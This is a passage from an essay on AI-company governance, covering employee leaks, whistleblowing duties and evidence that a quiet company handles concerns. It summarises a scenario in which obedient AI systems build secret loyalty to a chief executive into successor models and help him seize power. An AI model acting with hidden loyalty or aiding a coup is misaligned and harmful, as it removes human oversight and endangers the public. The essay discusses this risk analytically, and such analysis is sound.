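Baker and colleagues propose combining several methods so that an agreement does not depend on staff alone. But they expect that cheaters could evade the chip-based methods until researchers make substantial progress, so the first agreements might have to rely heavily on people.

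### Staff as a check on their leaders

Employees can also refuse to do something harmful. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that such refusals have limited leaders throughout history. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, and soldiers have often refused to help with coups. If AI systems that obey one person replace them, that limit disappears.

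In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive replaces the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and tells those systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him or her. That model builds the same loyalty into its successors. Eventually the armed forces adopt one of them, and it helps the executive seize power. No human engineer takes part, so nobody could refuse or tell a journalist.

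Human refusal has its own limits. One of Forethought's examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than obey, but the next official in line carried out the order. Their refusal drew attention to the abuse but didn't prevent it. Staff may also side with a leader against the people meant to supervise him, as most of OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 after the board fired the chief executive. Whether or not the board was right, a workforce devoted to its chief executive is a weak check on him.

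Forethought's scenario requires AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025 and a leader willing to seize power, but a milder version of the problem can arise without either. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, and a developer that halved its research staff would probably have fewer leaks even if its conduct and its employees' opinions stayed the same. Counting leaks per employee would correct for the smaller workforce, but not for AI work that no employee had seen.

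Forethought recommends telling a significant number of employees what a company's models can do and who is using them, and keeping staff involved in decisions even after AI could replace them. It treats whistleblower protection as a failsafe. It also suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent people if anyone asks for help with a coup. These alerts could partly replace missing human witnesses, though a leader who controlled training could try to remove the alerts.

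### Is it right to leak?

Leaks may do more harm than good, even if silence can hide a danger. A leaked training method helps competitors and perhaps thieves, and a single alarming test result can mislead readers who don't know how the test worked. Management may also become more secretive, as Google's did after staff relayed its weekly meetings to reporters. A leak can also set back safety work, which is what the three researchers OpenAI dismissed said the article about Astra did. These are good reasons to take a warning to a regulator or the board first, but they matter less if both have ignored it.

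Governments put up with more leaking than their rhetoric suggests. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen (2013) counted roughly a dozen American prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after the Espionage Act of 1917. He argues that officials are lenient partly because leaks are useful to them. Real leaks provide cover for "plants", the anonymous disclosures that leaders authorise. Pozen also argues that frequent leaks make a government more trustworthy over time, because they reassure the public that it would eventually hear about serious abuses and so give officials a reason not to commit them.

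Sagar (2013), in *Creaky Leviathan*, doubts that officials tolerate real leaks by choice. Well-informed observers can often guess who planted a story by asking whom it helps, so tolerating real leaks does little to disguise planted ones. He thinks legal, technical and political obstacles explain much of the leniency. Even if Sagar is right, leaks could still reassure the public, because people would hear about abuses whether or not officials wanted them to.

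Companies have less reason to be lenient, and AI developers do dismiss suspected leakers. But executives can plant stories too, so Pozen's argument still affects how to interpret the number of leaks. Some apparent leaks may be publicity, and a drop in the number may mean only that executives are planting fewer stories.

Whether an employee has a duty to disclose a danger is a harder question than whether she may. Van Loo, a law professor, wants society to see private employees as having a duty to the public as well as to shareholders. He would rather give them more confidential ways to contact regulators than have them leak, and he considers going public perhaps the worst outcome for both the employee and the company.

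The political theorist Sagar argues that government secrecy often prevents people from fully counting the harm that disclosures cause. This is a reason to doubt that there is any general duty to leak. An engineer who has only one memo faces the same problem, since she may not know which detail would help someone build a weapon, and she cannot take the memo back once she leaks it. A duty to leak would also demand a lot of her, since going public routinely ruins careers, according to Van Loo.

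Sagar's point is a stronger objection to publishing documents than to reporting a danger confidentially to someone who can assess it. The case for a duty to report is therefore strongest when the danger is grave, the evidence is good and a competent official will listen. If no such official exists, a leak may be justified, but it is hard to blame an employee who decides against it.

A leaker who breaks a secrecy rule has not necessarily done more harm than good. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers* points out that American officials may classify information even when the benefits of disclosing it plainly outweigh the harms. A confidentiality agreement that a company wrote to protect its own interests is no better a guide to what the public should know.

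### Signs that a company has earned its quiet

Outsiders can look for other evidence when a company has few leaks. The table lists some signs and how each could mislead.

| What to look for | If employees are content | If they are afraid, misled or paid to keep quiet | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety reports | Staff make them, and some change a decision | Staff make few, or managers close them without action | Managers can count trivial complaints |
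| Open disagreement | Critics of important policies keep their jobs and influence | Staff criticise only what leaders already criticise | Famous researchers may have more freedom than others |
| Former employees | They may speak freely and keep their shares | Contracts or the threat of losing money restrain them | Some stay quiet to protect friends or future jobs |
| Knowledge of risks | Many staff can read test results and the reasons for a release | Only a few trusted people can | Some secrecy is necessary for security |
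| Anonymous interviews by outsiders | Staff describe the same problems that managers admit | Staff describe problems that managers deny, or refuse to talk | Staff may doubt that the interviews are anonymous |

Having a hotline is weak evidence that a company handles concerns well. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory study, warns that such systems can create a false impression of compliance in a company where misconduct is common. Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports tended to face fewer lawsuits, so a hotline that nobody uses is also a reason to worry. The most useful figure would be the number of serious reports that led a company to delay a release or change a safeguard, preferably confirmed by an outside reviewer.

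A small calculation with invented numbers shows why these signs matter more than silence. Suppose that an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to deal with employees' concerns or to suppress them. Suppose also that a developer that deals with concerns has a 70% chance of a year without leaks, and one that suppresses them has a 60% chance. After a quiet year, the chance that this developer deals with concerns rises only from 50% to:

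0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.6) ≈ 54%

Now suppose that the company also releases its former employees from all non-disparagement agreements, reporters interview them, and none makes a serious allegation. If that has a 60% chance of happening at the good developer and a 20% chance at the bad one, the figure rises to:

(0.7 × 0.6) ÷ (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 78%

Former employees' silence would be much weaker evidence that they had no concerns if they could still lose money by speaking out. It would also be weak evidence if they believed, as Sofia Liguori did when she left Google DeepMind, that they could never criticise the company.
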